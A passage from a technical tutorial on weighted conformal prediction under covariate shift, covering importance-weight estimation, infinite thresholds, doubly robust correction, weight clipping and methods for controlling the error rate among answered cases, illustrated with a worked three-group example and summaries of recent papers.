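At α = 0.1, the threshold is the first score whose running total reaches 90%. On the source this is 0.40, which gives every input the set {1}, so the system answers every input and set coverage is 91.6%. With the same threshold on the target, set coverage is 75.1%, about 15 percentage points below the requested 90%.

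The weighted running total reaches 90% only at a score of 0.60. Inputs from A and B still get {1}, but C now gets {0, 1}, so the system declines it.

| At α = 0.1, on the target | Threshold | Answer rate | Set coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.40 | 100% | 75.1% |
| Weighted | 0.60 | 50% | 95.1% |

Coverage exceeds the intended 90% because the case "C, 0" makes up 20% of the target distribution, and the threshold must include or exclude all of it.

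The weighted system answers in groups A and B and declines in group C, as Chow's rule does at c = 0.2. The match is partly luck. The system's threshold of 0.60 corresponds to c = 0.40, which leads to the same decisions as c = 0.2 only because no group has an error probability between 0.2 and 0.4. The weighted system would give a single label to an input with an error probability of 0.3, while Chow's rule at c = 0.2 would decline it.

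The calibration set of 100 cases gives the same threshold. Its cases from A, B and C have total weights of 20, 30 and 50. A new input from C adds 5, so the calibration cases up to the threshold must have a total weight of at least 0.9 × 105 = 94.5. Cases with scores up to 0.40 have a total weight of 75.2, and those with scores up to 0.60 have a total weight of 95.2, so the threshold is 0.60. This total exceeds the minimum by only 0.7, and a slightly different calibration sample could have raised the threshold for C to 0.85.

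### When the threshold is infinite

The shares of the calibration cases add up to 1 minus the test-point share. If this total is below 1 − α, no finite threshold can satisfy the inequality, so the threshold is infinite exactly when the test-point share exceeds α. The set then contains every label, and the system abstains without any extra rule. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) states the same condition in terms of the calibration shares.

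At α = 0.1, the threshold is infinite when the input's own weight is more than one ninth of the total calibration weight. Weights average 1 on the source, so n calibration cases have a total weight of about n, and an input of weight w(x) needs roughly 9 × w(x) calibration cases for a finite threshold. That is 45 cases for group C. If C made up only 0.1% of the source, its weight would be 500 and it would need about 4,500 cases.

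Suppose the designer has only ten calibration cases, seven from A, two from B and one from C, all with label 1. Their total weight is 10.

| New input from | Weight | Test-point share | Threshold at α = 0.1 | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.286 | 2.8% | 0.40 | {1} |
| B | 1.5 | 13% | infinite | {0, 1} |
| C | 5 | 33% | infinite | {0, 1} |

The weights restrict the system to answering in group A, where ten source cases are enough. Without them, the threshold would be 0.40 for every input, and the system would answer in all three groups.

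These abstentions do not weaken the guarantee, because a set of all labels always contains the true one. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) notes that large or concentrated weights can push the threshold to infinity without changing the coverage guarantee. An operator who monitors only set coverage would miss the problem, since coverage is highest when the system abstains on every input.

An infinite threshold and an ambiguous input both produce the set {0, 1}, but they need different remedies. More calibration data would lower the test point's share of the total weight but would not help with ambiguity. The operator can tell the two cases apart by logging this share along with the set.

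The test-point share compares an input's weight with the total weight of the calibration set, so it does not measure how many calibration cases resemble the input. If a group D makes up 1% of both source and target, its weight is 1, and a calibration set of 100 cases has a 37% chance of containing none from D. The system would then apply a threshold learned entirely from other groups, even though the test-point share for D would still be only about 1%.

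Weighting can also be a mistake when the shift doesn't affect the labels. Pournaderi describes a case with two independent features, where only the first affects the label and only the second shifts. A shift of 2.5 standard deviations makes the weights so uneven that 500 calibration cases have an effective sample size of about one. Many inputs then get infinite thresholds, even though ordinary conformal prediction on the first feature would be exactly valid.

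In a harder simulation with a similarly severe shift and 500 calibration cases, 37.8% of the prediction sets were infinite. Pournaderi reduced this to 8.0% by computing the weights from a one-dimensional summary of the features, and average coverage was 92.3% for a 90% target. But dropping features can break the covariate-shift assumption, as discussed in the first section.

### What the guarantee averages over

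The probability in the theorem is an average over the draw of the calibration set, the new input and its label, with the trained model held fixed. In the three-group example, the overall coverage of 95.1% combines 98% in A, 85% in B and 100% in C. B is the only group below the 90% target, and the system answers every input in it. The automatic coverage in C, where the system never answers, offsets the misses in B.

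Coverage also varies between calibration sets, and a designer has only one. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) addresses this by computing the weighted quantile at a stricter level, so that most calibration sets reach the target coverage.

Guaranteeing coverage for each input is much harder than guaranteeing it on average. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof that, for continuous inputs, a guarantee for each input leads to useless sets. If a method covers the true label with probability 1 − α at every input, whatever the distribution, then its set at any given input must contain, on average, at least a fraction 1 − α of all labels. For two classes and α = 0.1, that is at least 1.8 labels, which is no better than returning both labels 90% of the time and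 an empty set otherwise.

The reason is that calibration data almost never contain the exact input in question, so they would look the same even if all labels were equally likely at that input. The method has to cover the true label in that case too, so it must return nearly every label.

The result does not apply to inputs that recur, such as the three groups. A designer with enough data can calibrate each group separately. At α = 0.1, group A then gets the set {1}, and B and C get {0, 1}, because a single label in B would be right only 85% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage at every input implies coverage under every covariate shift, so these sets need no weights at either site.

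They do lower the answer rate on the target from 50% to 20% and raise the expected cost at c = 0.2 from 0.149 to 0.164. The weighted method's guarantee is weaker. It applies only to average coverage on one known target, and a third site with a different mix of inputs would need new weights.

### The smallest sets under known weights

Many scores give valid sets, but the sets can differ in size. Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, shows that when the weights are known, the best score is 1/f(y | x), where f(y | x) is the true probability of the label, or its density if the label is a number. Combined with weighted calibration that randomises at the threshold, this score gives the smallest average set on the target among all rules that reach the required coverage on all weighted exchangeable data. The result holds for any number of calibration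 cases.

The weights affect the threshold but not the ideal score. Adding a label y to the set for x increases the set's size by 1 and its chance of containing the true label by f(y | x), so the most probable labels add the most coverage for their size. A higher weight on x scales its contributions to average size and average coverage equally, so the weight cancels in the ratio of coverage to size. A designer who moves the system to a new site can therefore keep the same ideal score and recompute only the threshold.

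Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas proved the corresponding result without weights. They treat choosing a set as a hypothesis test, where leaving out the true label is a false rejection and the size of the set measures how often the test fails to reject wrong labels. The Neyman–Pearson lemma then identifies the best test.

The score of 1 minus the label's probability ranks labels in the same order as 1/f(y | x), so the three-group example already uses an optimal score and lacks only randomisation. If the true distribution is known, including labels with scores up to 0.40 gives 75.1% coverage on the target, and adding label 0 for all inputs from C raises coverage by another 20 percentage points. To reach exactly 90%, the system includes label 0 for a random 74.5% of inputs from C and returns {1} for the rest. This reduces the average set size from 1.5 labels to 1.37.

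Although randomisation reduces the average set size, it makes the system answer a quarter of the inputs in C, where it is wrong 40% of the time. At c = 0.2, this raises the expected cost from 0.149 to about 0.175. Average set size is a sensible objective if a person will use the sets, but a poor one if the system discards every set with more than one label.

The optimal score also requires the true label probabilities. With estimated probabilities, the coverage guarantee still holds, but the sets may be larger than necessary. Li bounds the excess by the average total error in the estimated probabilities (summed over labels) divided by the smallest true probability. In the example, the smallest true probability is 0.02, so an average total error of 0.002 adds at most 0.1 labels to the average set. The bound is weak when some labels are very unlikely, as they usually are with many classes.

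Li's experiments covered 36 simulated settings and four public datasets, all with numerical labels. Inverse-density scores gave shorter average sets in most cases in targeted comparisons with other weighted methods at low coverage levels and under strong shifts. Some methods achieved different coverage, which makes their set lengths harder to compare.

### Conditional shift

Weighted conformal sets, like weighted Venn-Abers pairs, do not adjust for conditional shift. Suppose the probability of class 1 in B falls from 0.85 to 0.60 at the new site. The weighted threshold stays at 0.60, and B still gets {1}. Set coverage falls from 95.1% to 87.6%, below the target of 90%, and the selective risk rises from 9.8% to 24.8%.

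If the probability instead falls in C, from 0.60 to 0.50, set coverage stays at 95.1% because the system already returns both labels there.

In principle, weights that depend on both the input and the label solve the problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the coverage guarantee holds for any shift with overlap if each case's weight is the joint density of its input and label in the target, divided by their joint density in the source. The threshold may then differ between candidate labels. In the example with the changed B, cases from B would have a weight of 1.06 if their label is 1 and 4 if it is 0. The threshold would rise to 0.85, and the system would decline B as well as C.

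But a designer cannot compute those weights without knowing how the labels in B have changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues name covariate shift and label shift as two main cases where estimating the weights is feasible. Under label shift, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same, so the weights depend only on the label.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that wrong weights can lower set coverage below 1 − α by at most half their average absolute error, after the weights are scaled to average 1 on the source. The bound also applies under conditional shift, where weights that ignore the label are wrong. If those weights are correct for the inputs, the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the source and target label distributions given the input, averaged over target inputs.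 For the change in B, this is 0.30 × (0.85 − 0.60) = 0.075, so the guarantee falls from 90% to 82.5%. To use this bound, the designer needs some idea of how large the change is.

The same limit applies to weights computed from too few features. In the previous section's example, a change in the mix of B1 and B2 lowered B's probability of class 1 from 0.85 to 0.65. If the designer weights by group alone, the bound on the coverage loss is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. Actual set coverage is 89.1%, just under the target. Pournaderi proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. When the bound is 2.5 percentage points and α = 0.1, there are problems where any rule that picks a threshold for a given score misses its target by at least 2 points, even with unlimited calibration data.

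Methods that handle conditional shift need target labels or further assumptions. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, combine many labelled source cases with a few labelled target cases. They assume that the shift preserves order, so an input that is more likely than another to belong to a class on the source is also more likely to on the target. A fall in B's probability from 0.85 to 0.70 would satisfy this, but a fall below C's 0.60 would not. In medicine, the assumption might be that smokers have a higher risk of a disease than non-smokers in both populations, even if the risks differ between the two.

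In *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) separate the two causes of lost coverage. They use importance weights to correct for covariate shift and train the model's internal representation to reduce the remaining loss. On six datasets, this cut the gap between actual and intended coverage to 3.2%, with sets 37% smaller on average than those of a method designed for the worst case.

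## Estimating the importance weights

The coverage theorems for weighted Venn-Abers pairs and weighted conformal sets assume that the designer knows w(x). In practice, the designer has labelled source cases and some unlabelled target inputs, and has to estimate the weights by comparing the two sets of inputs. With three groups, the designer can count the inputs from each group in each set. Photographs and patient records almost never repeat exactly, so for these the designer needs an estimator that generalises from one input to similar ones.

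### Separating source from target

The most common estimator is a second classifier, trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. Pool n_s source inputs with n_t target inputs, and let η(x) be the probability that an input x from this pool came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

η(x)/(1 − η(x)) = (n_t × target density of x)/(n_s × source density of x).

Rearranging gives the weight:

w(x) = (n_s/n_t) × η(x)/(1 − η(x)).

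Suppose the pool has 1,000 source inputs, 100 of them from group C, and 500 target inputs, 250 of them from group C. Then η is 250/350 for C, the odds are 2.5, and multiplying by n_s/n_t = 1,000/500 gives a weight of 5. This factor is the same for every input, so it cancels in a weighted quantile.

The formula is very sensitive to η when η is close to 1. With equal sample sizes, η = 0.99 gives a weight of 99, while η = 0.9999 gives 9,999. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses this kind of example to prove that a classifier with an arbitrarily small error in η can still produce arbitrarily large errors in the weights.

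With many features and few inputs, the classifier may separate the two samples almost perfectly, even where the distributions overlap. Suppose it assigns η = 0.001 to each of 1,000 calibration inputs and 0.999 to a new target input. The calibration weights add up to about 1, while the new input has a weight of 999. Its test-point share is 99.9%, so the threshold is infinite and the system abstains, as it would on any similar input, even if it is easy to classify.

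In 2020, Pampari and Ermon blamed this kind of overfitting for some of their failures. They calibrated an image classifier with estimated weights, using features that were meant to look alike on source and target. With online product images as the source and digital camera photographs as the target, calibration raised the calibration error from 0.038 to 0.125. In the opposite direction, it lowered the error from 0.147 to 0.060. In a separate test they added noise to the true weights, and with enough noise, weighted calibration did worse than no calibration.

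### Fitting the ratio directly

A designer can also fit the weight function without going through a probability. Kimura and Hino describe two such methods. Least-squares importance fitting looks for the function ŵ with the smallest average squared distance from w over the source. The true w is unknown, but w times the source density is the target density, so

source average of (ŵ − w)² = source average of ŵ² − 2 × target average of ŵ + a constant.

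Both averages can be estimated from samples. For group C, an estimated weight v contributes 0.10v² − 2 × 0.50v to the objective, which is smallest at v = 5. The other method, KLIEP, maximises the target average of log ŵ while keeping the source average of ŵ at 1.

Both methods struggle when source and target are far apart. Where the sample has target inputs but no source inputs, raising ŵ improves the fit with no penalty, so a flexible model can increase the weight without limit. Telescoping estimators build a chain of intermediate datasets between source and target, then multiply the estimated ratios between neighbouring datasets. For example, a weight of 500 could be the product of three ratios of about 8, each easier to estimate.

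Predicting how a patient would have responded to another treatment is a covariate-shift problem, because the patients who received that treatment are the source and the others are the target. *Asymptotically Efficient Conformal Inference for Individual Treatment Effects under Multivalued Treatments* (2026) fits the importance weights directly to avoid unstable classifier-based weights.

### Density estimation and kernel mean matching

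Kernel density estimation places a small bump at each data point and adds up the bumps to get a density. The designer estimates the source and target densities this way, then divides the target density by the source density to get the weights. The method needs many points near each input, which is unrealistic in high dimensions. Splitting each axis in half gives 256 cells in 8 dimensions and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ in 64. The division also magnifies small errors where the estimated source density is close to zero.

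Kernel mean matching does not estimate densities at all. It chooses one weight for each source input so that weighted source averages match target averages for a large family of smooth functions. Let φ(x) be the list of values these functions take at x. For n source inputs xᵢ and m target inputs zⱼ, the method minimises

‖(1/n) Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ φ(zⱼ)‖²

subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ B and an average weight close to 1. A kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, lets the computer do this without writing out φ. The distance being minimised is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest gap between the two averages over functions of bounded size.

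The cap B prevents the very large weights that a classifier can produce, but it causes bias where the true weight exceeds B. With B = 3, cases from C could represent only about 30% of the target instead of 50%. The result also depends on the kernel's width, which determines how close two inputs must be to count as similar.

Kernel matching weights the calibration cases but gives no formula for w(x) at a new input, and KMM-CP leaves the test point's share of the weight out of its threshold. The calibration shares then add up to 1, so the threshold is always finite. The system loses the finite-sample guarantee and no longer abstains automatically when an input's weight is too large relative to the calibration weights.

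### How much coverage wrong weights can cost

Half the average absolute error of the weights, scaled to average 1 on the source, limits the loss of set coverage, as the previous section explained. *Localized conformal inference for individual treatment effects* (2026) cites a bound of the same kind for treatment effects. Suppose the estimated weights imply target shares of 30%, 30% and 40% for the three groups, when the true shares are 20%, 30% and 50%. The weights are then 0.429, 1.5 and 4, and the bound is

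½ × (0.70 × 0.143 + 0.10 × 1) = 0.10.

At α = 0.1, the guarantee drops from 90% to 80%. Actual coverage is still 95.1%, because the threshold stays at 0.60. The bound allows for the worst case, where the errors fall on exactly the cases that determine the threshold.

The designer cannot compute this bound without the true weights, and no method can fully avoid the problem. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) considers continuous inputs and numerical labels, with both the weights and the distribution of labels given inputs unknown. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α from a finite sample under every covariate shift, its set must include almost any given label with probability at least 1 − α, so the set's average length is infinite when labels can take any real value. Such a method would also provide a test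 of whether labels depend on the site once the inputs are known, and earlier work proved that no useful test of this exists without further assumptions.

For kernel matching, Laghuvarapu and colleagues prove a bound with terms for bias and variance. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration labels, set coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

H × MMD + 2ε + (5 + √(½ ln(1/δ)))/√ESS.

H and ε describe how well smooth functions approximate the distribution of scores at each input, and ESS is the effective sample size, which falls as the weights become more uneven. At δ = 0.1, the last term is about 6.07/√ESS. With 6,169 equally weighted cases, the largest calibration set in the paper's experiments, this term is still about 0.077. The bound gives designers a reason to seek a close match and even weights, but it is too loose to certify a system.

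### Doubly robust correction

A second model can compensate for errors in the weights. Let m(t, x) be the probability that the true label's score is at most t, given input x. If the designer knew m, averaging it over target inputs would give the set coverage at threshold t without any weights. Yang and colleagues combine an estimate of m with estimated weights:

coverage at t = target average of m̂(t, x) + source average of ŵ(x) × (I − m̂(t, x)),

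where I is 1 if the case's score is at most t and 0 otherwise. The second term uses source labels to correct the model's errors. The designer chooses the smallest t at which the estimate reaches 1 − α.

In the three-group example with t = 0.40, the true target coverage is 75.1%. If the model is right about A and B but gives 0.90 for C instead of the true 0.60, its target average is 90.1%, which would pass at α = 0.1. With the correct weights, the correction is 0.10 × 5 × (0.60 − 0.90) = −0.15, which lowers the estimate to 75.1%. If the weight for C is wrong but the model is right, the correction averages zero and the estimate is again 75.1%.

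If C's weight is 4 and the model gives 0.90, the estimate is 78.1%. The error of 0.03 is the product of the two mistakes and C's source share, 1 × 0.30 × 0.10, so small errors in both models have little effect on the estimate. But the ordinary weighted estimate with the same wrong weight is 76.8%, which is closer to the true value, so the correction can increase the error when the second model is poor.

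The method assumes that the label distribution given x is unchanged, that source and target overlap, and that at least one of the two estimates converges to the truth. Even then, the coverage guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. Yang and colleagues recommend fitting the two models on one part of the data and choosing the threshold on another, which avoids restrictions on how complex the models can be.

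Lei and Candès (2020) had already found a weaker form of this protection in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*. Their weighted prediction sets reach the intended coverage in large samples if the designer consistently estimates either the weights or the conditional quantiles of the outcome. According to Yang and colleagues, the coverage error of these sets is of the order of the smaller of the two estimation errors, not their product, and the result may depend on using a quantile-based score.

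### Clipping and flattening

A few large weights can make an estimate unstable even if every weight is correct. Clipping replaces any weight above a limit with the limit. Flattening raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives no correction for the shift and λ = 1 gives the full correction. Both methods reduce variance but add some bias.

The next table lists estimates of the error rate of a system that answers every input in the three-group example. The true target rate is 24.9%. Each estimate divides the total weight of the errors by the total weight of all cases. The last three columns give the approximate root-mean-square error, in percentage points, for different numbers of calibration cases, based on a large-sample formula.

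| Weights | A, B, C | Estimate with unlimited data | 25 cases | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (λ = 0) | 1, 1, 1 | 8.4% | 17.4 | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| Flattened (λ = 0.5) | 0.53, 1.22, 2.24 | 15.9% | 13.8 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
| Clipped at 3 | 0.29, 1.5, 3 | 21.1% | 14.4 | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Full (λ = 1) | 0.29, 1.5, 5 | 24.9% | 17.0 | 8.5 | 2.7 |

With 25 cases, flattening does best and full weighting is hardly better than none. Clipping does slightly better than the others at 100 cases, and full weighting does best at 1,000. Kimura and Hino describe a third option, relative weights, which divide the target density by a mixture of both densities. If the target makes up a fifth of the mixture, no weight can exceed 5.

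The bias can affect which inputs the system answers. At α = 0.2, correct weights give a conformal threshold of 0.60. With λ = 0.5, the weighted share of scores up to 0.40 is 84%, so the threshold falls to 0.40 and actual coverage drops to 75.1%, below the 80% target.

Clipping can also remove a useful warning, the infinite threshold that results from having too few calibration cases. In the previous section's example where group C made up 0.1% of the source, a finite threshold for C required about 4,500 calibration cases. With all weights clipped at 3, about 54 would be enough, although a set of that size would usually contain no case from C. A designer who clips the calibration weights should therefore still check the new input's unclipped weight.

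Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, average linear regressions fitted with several values of λ instead of choosing one value. They choose the proportions from the data. If the linear model is correct, the average moves towards the unweighted fit, because a correct model needs no adjustment for the target. A conformal threshold can still need weighting when the model is correct. For example, the three-group model gives the true probabilities, but its unweighted threshold gives too little coverage on the target.

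### KMM-CP on molecules

Laghuvarapu and colleagues compared the estimators on five datasets for predicting properties of molecules:

- AMES: whether a molecule causes mutations
- Tox21: toxicity in a range of laboratory tests
- BBB-Martins: whether it crosses the blood–brain barrier
- hERG: toxicity to the heart
- HIV: whether it stops the virus from replicating

The datasets range from 2,033 to 41,132 molecules. To create a shift, the researchers described each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of yes-or-no structural features, and used the 15% of molecules farthest from the dataset's centre as the test set. They trained a graph neural network on part of the remainder and estimated the weights from its last hidden layer, which represents each molecule with 64 numbers. They capped the kernel-matching weights at 30 throughout.

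The table gives the average absolute gap between actual and intended set coverage, over targets from 50% to 90% and five training runs.

| Weights | AMES | Tox21 | BBB-Martins | hERG | HIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 0.409 | 0.424 | 0.034 | 0.185 |
| Kernel density, 64 dimensions | 0.137 | 0.323 | 0.364 | 0.096 | 0.291 |
| Kernel density, 8 dimensions | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.329 | 0.031 | 0.145 |
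| Logistic classifier | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.396 | 0.020 | 0.297 |
| Kernel matching | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.319 | 0.028 | 0.087 |
| Selective kernel matching | 0.065 | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.009 | 0.013 |

Among the methods that kept every test molecule, kernel matching did best on four datasets and the logistic classifier did best on hERG, where the shift did the least damage. On HIV, the classifier did worse than using no weights. Its prediction sets had 99.7% coverage at every target from 50% to 95%. The paper does not give a cause, but a single calibration molecule with a very high score and more than 45% of the total weight would produce this pattern.

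The average gap treats too much coverage and too little as equally bad. On Tox21 at the 90% target, the logistic weights gave 93.1% coverage and kernel matching gave 84.7%, so a user who needs at least 90% would prefer the logistic weights despite their worse average gap. No method came close to 90% on BBB-Martins, which had only 305 calibration molecules. Coverage there was 71.9% with kernel matching and 68.5% with the selective variant. The 64 numbers may also leave out features that affect the label, in which case the covariate-shift assumption fails for them.

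The selective variant gives each target input a selection weight aⱼ between 0 and 1 and chooses both sets of weights together, minimising

‖(1/n) Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ aⱼ φ(zⱼ)‖².

The average of the aⱼ must be at least 0.5, and the average source weight must be close to that average. Target molecules with no similar source molecules are hard to match, so their selection weights tend towards 0. The method then drops every molecule with a selection weight below 0.2 and runs ordinary kernel matching on the rest. It does not use the predicted labels, so it abstains because of novelty rather than ambiguity.

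The method kept between 58% (Tox21) and 77% (hERG) of the test molecules, although the setting requires only half the selection weight. Its gaps cover only those molecules, while every other row covers the whole test set, so the figures are not directly comparable. The selective variant produced the paper's main result, a gap 55% smaller than that of 8-dimensional density estimation, averaged over the datasets. Kernel matching on all molecules reduced the gap by 19%. A fair test would apply the other estimators to the same retained molecules.

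### When estimated weights beat the true ones

In November 2026, Pournaderi worked out how estimating the weights changes how much set coverage varies between calibration sets. If the weights are known and their mean square is finite, the coverage error is approximately normal in large samples and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Estimating the weights adds a second error, which matters only if mistakes in the weights are related to the scores. Estimating them from the calibration inputs can make the two errors partly cancel.

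Suppose a calibration set of 100 happens to contain 66 cases from A, 20 from B and 14 from C. The true weights would give C 59% of the total weight, although C makes up only 50% of the target. Weights based on the actual counts would give each C case a weight of 0.50/0.14 = 3.6 and restore C's share to 50%. Weights estimated from a separate source sample could not correct this imbalance and would add sampling error.

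Pournaderi tested this with a normally distributed input whose mean shifts by one standard deviation. The designer estimates the shift from the difference between the source and target sample means. The test used 2,000 calibration cases and a coverage target of 80%.

| Source inputs used for the weights | Target inputs | Predicted variance (scaled by n) | Standard deviation of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
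| True weights, no estimation | – | 0.736 | 1.92 points |
| Calibration inputs | 8,000 | 0.718 | 1.89 points |
| Calibration inputs | 2,000 | 0.736 | 1.92 points |
| Calibration inputs | 500 | 0.812 | 2.01 points |
| Separate sample of 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.787 | 1.98 points |

Simulations agreed with these predictions, but the differences were too small to matter much in practice. They were larger in a second example with a bounded weight function, where the effect of reusing the calibration inputs ranged from a 69% increase in variance with few target inputs to a 10% decrease with many.

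A safety margin added to the coverage target also has to account for error in the estimated weights. Designers often set the margin with the bootstrap, which repeats the calibration on resampled data. If the bootstrap keeps the weights fixed, it leaves out this error. In the second example, margins set this way were meant to fail 10% of the time but failed between 8% and 17% of the time. Resampling all the inputs and re-estimating the weights each time gave the intended rate.

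Estimated weights can outperform known weights because the standard weighted threshold does not use all the available information, even when the weights are known. No regular method has a lower variance in large samples only if the weights are uncorrelated on the target with whether the set contains the true label; in that case the threshold is called efficient. Otherwise, the designer can improve the threshold by using the fact that the true weights average 1 on the source. If the calibration weights average more than 1, the sample contains too many high-weight cases, and the corrected method adjusts for them.

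In the three-group example, this correction reduces the variance of the estimated coverage at a threshold of 0.40 by about 7%, but the finite-sample guarantee no longer holds. Weights based on counts reduce the variance by about 5% when there are as many target inputs as calibration cases.

Pournaderi's results for estimated weights assume that the fitted family of weight functions contains the true one. Estimating the weights from group counts meets this condition, but a logistic classifier on 64-dimensional embeddings may not, and the resulting bias would not shrink as the samples grow.

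## Controlling the error rate among answered cases

The coverage guarantee for weighted conformal sets averages over every input, including those on which the system abstains. People who rely on the system's answers face its selective risk, which can be far higher than α.

### How far apart the two rates can be

A wrong answer from a single-label set is also a miss, and the sets miss the true label on at most a share α of inputs. At most a share α of all inputs therefore get a wrong answer. Dividing by the answer rate gives

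selective risk ≤ α / answer rate.

In the three-group example, weighted sets at α = 0.05 have a threshold of 0.60. The system answers in groups A and B, which make up half of the target, so the bound on the error rate among answered cases is 0.05/0.50 = 10%. The sets cover the true label 95.1% of the time, but 9.8% of the answers are wrong because every miss falls on an input that the system answers.

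Lowering α is an unreliable fix because it can also lower the answer rate. At α = 0.025, the threshold rises to 0.85 and the system answers only in A. Selective risk drops to 2%, but the bound weakens to 0.025/0.20 = 12.5%.

The gap can be extreme when the label of interest is rare. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) screened molecules for activity against HIV, where only 3% were active, and selected those whose prediction set was {1}. At 90% set coverage, about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. About a tenth of all molecules were selected at this level, so about 70% of the selections would have been wrong even if they had included every active molecule. At 99% coverage, more than 35% of the selected molecules were still inactive.

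An operator with labelled data from the target can at least measure the error rate among answered cases. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* (Feng, Sondhi and colleagues, 2019) estimates the coverage of its prediction sets among accepted inputs, with a large-sample confidence interval. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) constructs prediction sets whose coverage holds for the selected inputs. The methods below instead choose which inputs to answer so that the error rate among them stays under a cap q.

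### Conformal selection

Jin and Candès's method treats each answer as a hypothesis test, with "this answer is wrong" as the hypothesis to reject. It needs a risk score s(x), which should be low for inputs that the classifier is likely to get right. For a batch of m new inputs and n calibration cases, it can run as follows:

1. For each new input, count the calibration cases that the classifier gets wrong and whose risk score is no higher than the new input's.
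2. Add 1 and divide by n + 1. The result is the input's conformal p-value.
3. Sort the p-values and find the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most qk/m.
4. Answer those k inputs and abstain on the rest.

If the answer to a new input is wrong, its p-value is its rank among all the wrong cases, divided by n + 1. At most t(n + 1) cases can have a p-value of t or less in this sense, and under exchangeability each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Hence

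P(answer is wrong and p ≤ t) ≤ t.

Step 3 is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to run many tests at once. The product m × p estimates how many wrong answers the system would give if it answered every input at least as safe as this one. Dividing that product by k, the number of answers, gives an estimated selective risk, and the procedure keeps this estimate at or below q.

The 100 calibration cases from the earlier sections contain one error in A, three in B and four in C. The p-values are 2/101 = 0.020 for A, 5/101 = 0.050 for B and 9/101 = 0.089 for C. Suppose a batch of 100 source inputs has the usual 70 in A, 20 in B and 10 in C. With a 6% cap, the limit at k = 90 is 0.054, so the system answers in A and B. With a 5% cap, the limit is 0.045 and the system answers only in A, although A and B together have a true selective risk of 4.9%. Without the 1 added in step 2, the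 p-value for B would be about 0.040 and the system would answer in B as well.

The method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of a batch's answers that are wrong. A batch without answers counts as zero. A system that gives no answers in most batches can therefore meet a low limit on this rate even if many of its answers in the remaining batches are wrong.

Under covariate shift, the p-value uses weights in place of counts:

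p = (w(x) + weight of the calibration errors with scores up to s(x)) / (w(x) + total calibration weight).

On the target, this gives 0.006 for A, 0.062 for B and 0.284 for C. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) proves that the inequality above still holds for each input. But the proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg step no longer applies, because it relies on a form of positive dependence between p-values that the weights can destroy. The paper's replacement, weighted conformalized selection, uses auxiliary p-values to set a separate threshold for each input, which restores the guarantee when the weights are known.

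### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends conformal prediction from set coverage to other bounded losses, provided that the loss can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. For abstention, let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. The system then uses the most permissive threshold t for which

(1 + number of calibration errors with risk scores up to t) / (n + 1) ≤ q.

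If the model answers whenever the conformal p-value is at most q, the next input gets a wrong answer with probability at most q. This rule caps generalized risk, the share of all inputs answered wrongly, and can be applied to one input at a time.

The weighted version compares the weighted p-value with q, so its threshold depends on the new input's weight, as the weighted quantile does. At q = 0.10, the unweighted rule answers every target input, because even C's p-value of 0.089 is below q, and 24.9% of inputs get a wrong answer. The weighted rule answers only in A and B, and 4.9% of inputs get a wrong answer. The guarantee holds for known weights of any size, but the 2022 paper left estimated weights to later work.

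Selective risk does not fit this scheme directly because it is a ratio of two averages. One can instead assign a loss of 1 − q to a wrong answer, −q to a correct answer and 0 to an abstention. The average loss is then at most zero exactly when selective risk is at most q. But this loss can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, so the original proof does not apply. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) analyses such losses over a finite list of thresholds and extends the analysis to known importance weights. Large weights may require more calibration data before the bounds become informative.

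### Learn-then-test

The guarantees so far average over calibration sets. Learn-then-test gives a different promise: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold's true risk is at most q. For selective risk without shift, one version runs as follows:

1. Before looking at the calibration data, list the candidate thresholds from most cautious to most permissive.
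2. At the first threshold, count the calibration cases that the system would answer and the errors among them.
3. Compute the binomial probability of seeing that few errors or fewer if the error rate were exactly q.
4. If this probability is at most δ, accept the threshold and test the next one. Stop at the first failure.
5. Use the last accepted threshold, or abstain on everything if there is none.

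The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if it accepts the first unsafe one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ.

Suppose 1,000 source cases contain 14 errors among 700 from A, 30 among 200 from B and 40 among 100 from C. With q = 5% and δ = 0.1, answering only in A passes easily. Answering in A and B gives 44 errors in 900, but a system with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that well almost half the time, so learn-then-test stops at A, with an answer rate of 70%. It would need roughly 70,000 calibration cases to admit B, because the true error rate of 4.9% is so close to the cap. On the same 1,000 cases, conformal selection narrowly admits B if the batch has the usual mix of A, B and C, for an answer rate of 90%.

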